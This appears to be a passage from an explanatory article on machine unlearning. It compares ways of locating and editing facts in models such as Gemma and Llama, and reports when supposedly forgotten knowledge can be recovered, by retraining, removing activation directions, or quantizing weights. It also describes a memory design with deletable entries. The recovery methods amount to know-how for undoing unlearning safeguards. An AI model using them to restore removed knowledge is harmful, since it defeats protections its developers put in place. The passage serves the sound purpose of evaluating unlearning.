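Output tracing selects components by their effect on the final answer. It includes causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation. Fact lookup instead selects the feed-forward layers that add the fact to the residual stream for later components to read. For facts about athletes, it used simple classifiers trained to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. It selected the early layers where accuracy rose sharply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B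 and Llama-3-8B.

CounterFact has too many different answers for such classifiers, so the researchers used activation patching in two stages. They first found the attention heads and feed-forward layers that affect the answer directly, then the earlier feed-forward layers that affect it through those components.

The sports data covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues made the models forget every basketball player's sport. They then tested the models on the same players using multiple-choice questions with four sports as options.

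| Components trained | Forgotten facts, original format | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

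With attribution patching, the model seemed to have lost the fact for every basketball player, but it chose the right sport for about three-quarters of them when the format changed. Training had apparently blocked one way of expressing the fact. Fact lookup did much better than attribution patching, but only 8.6 percentage points better than training the whole model. The side effects on MMLU were similar for all five methods.

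Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice test, so a score of 11% suggests that the model was avoiding the right answer. All the basketball players were in the set to forget, so a model could pass by avoiding basketball altogether.

A second experiment avoids this weakness. Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each. Only the edits to fact-lookup components carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40% more often than after edits to other components. On CounterFact, editing the fact-lookup components again worked best when the format changed, and it had slightly milder side effects on similar facts.

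They also repeated Deeb and Roger's test by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits. It also recovered fairly little after edits to the whole model or to random components, so fact lookup has a clear advantage mainly over output tracing. If the 20% is plain accuracy, it is below the 33% that guessing among three sports would give. In that case, the model may still have been giving the false answers it had learned, and the low score doesn't show that the true ones were gone.

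The activations help explain the difference. After edits guided by output tracing, a classifier could still identify the original sport from early layers almost perfectly, so the model was still looking up the fact and the edits took effect in later layers. After fact-lookup edits, the original sport was much harder to identify.

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. These results agree, but they suggest that locating a fact can help if researchers look for where it enters the residual stream. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods, because in one CounterFact test the components chosen by causal tracing included 36% of the lookup parameters.

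The results are consistent with early feed-forward layers storing the athlete's sport, but damage to an address in those layers could also remove the sport from every format. Asking about the athlete's team and birthplace would help distinguish these explanations.

### When nothing comes back

Recovering a fact is strong evidence that it remained in the model, provided that a model that never learned the fact can't produce it after the same treatment. Failing to recover a fact is weaker evidence that it was removed, and how much weaker depends on how reliably the test finds hidden facts.

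Suppose unlearning is equally likely to have removed a fact or hidden it, and a recovery test never recovers a fact that is gone. If the test finds 90% of hidden facts, a failed recovery lowers the probability that the fact remains from 50% to about 9%. If the test finds only 30%, the probability falls to 41%. Deeb and Roger's test on deliberately hidden birthdays matters because a failed recovery is strong evidence of removal only if the test finds most hidden facts.

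Guo and colleagues met this problem on CounterFact, where retraining recovered no more than 7% regardless of which components they had trained. They concluded that the test was too weak, not that every method had removed the facts. Deeb and Roger note that the test could also fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not restore the others. If the toy network had a separate wire for each of the four capitals and unlearning cut them all, "Paris" would still be missing after the other three wires were repaired.

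Different tests can also give different results. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that removing a chosen direction from the activations of unlearned models brought back forgotten knowledge for some unlearning methods, while removing control directions had no significant effect. There was no confirmed recovery for gradient difference, one of the methods for which Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% by retraining. The experiments differ in other ways, so their results don't contradict each other. But someone who had only tried removing directions might have concluded that gradient difference removes knowledge.

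Unlearning may also fail without any attempt to recover the facts. The title of *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* suggests that storing the weights at lower numerical precision can undo unlearning. Rounding could have this effect if unlearning changes the weights only slightly. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, both values round to 0.5 at one decimal place.

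*From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) reports that image classifiers had about 50% accuracy on forgotten images after unlearning. Further training only on images the models were supposed to keep raised this to nearly 100%, and the same thing happened with many unlearning methods. A model trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%, so the extra training couldn't have taught the right labels by itself. Facts in language models may not behave the same way, but this result makes low accuracy straight after unlearning even weaker evidence of removal.

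### Deleting an entry from an editable memory

Designers could avoid the search for stored information by giving a model a memory with separate entries. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, did this for image classification with a system called MUNKEY:

1. A frozen network turns each training image into a key.
2. Training learns a separate value vector for each image, which the classifier receives together with the image.
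3. For a new image, the system finds the four most similar keys and makes a prediction with the value attached to each. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to closer matches.
4. To forget an image, the operator deletes its key and value. No other weights change.

Deletion works only if the shared weights haven't also memorized the image. During training, the system therefore sometimes hides the image or its value to keep the classifier from relying on just one of them. It also sometimes replaces an image's value with a mixture of its neighbours' values, which prepares the classifier to work without that entry.

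Laguna and colleagues compared this design with a version that gave the classifier the fixed keys instead of learned values. They deleted entries from both versions and compared each with the same design retrained without the deleted images. The table shows the results on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday images. The membership test predicts from the model's confidence whether an image was in its training data, and a score of 50 is no better than chance.

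| Version | Accuracy on deleted images | Accuracy when retrained without them | Membership score after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed keys | 99.99% | 68.34% | 77.3 |
| Learned values | 71.73% | 70.62% | 51.2 |

A model can recognise a deleted picture of a dog from other pictures of dogs, so an accuracy of 71.73% doesn't mean that deletion failed. The retrained model's accuracy shows how much to expect from such similarities. The fixed-key version scored over 31 percentage points more than its retrained counterpart, so its other weights must have kept information about the deleted images. Training had apparently put that information into the shared weights because this version had no value to learn for each image.

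A comparison with another retrieval-based classifier led to the same conclusion, that deleting information from an editable memory works less well unless the model has been trained for deletion. Even the version with learned values may leave small traces of deleted images. On CIFAR-100, another image collection, it scored 80.80% on deleted images, compared with 76.05% for the retrained model.

Laguna and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and their membership tests use only the model's outputs. Further training on the remaining images, as in *From Dormant to Deleted*, would be a harder test. The same problem could arise in a language model with a separate memory, such as Engram, because deleting a table entry would remove a fact only if the attention and expert layers hadn't also learned it.
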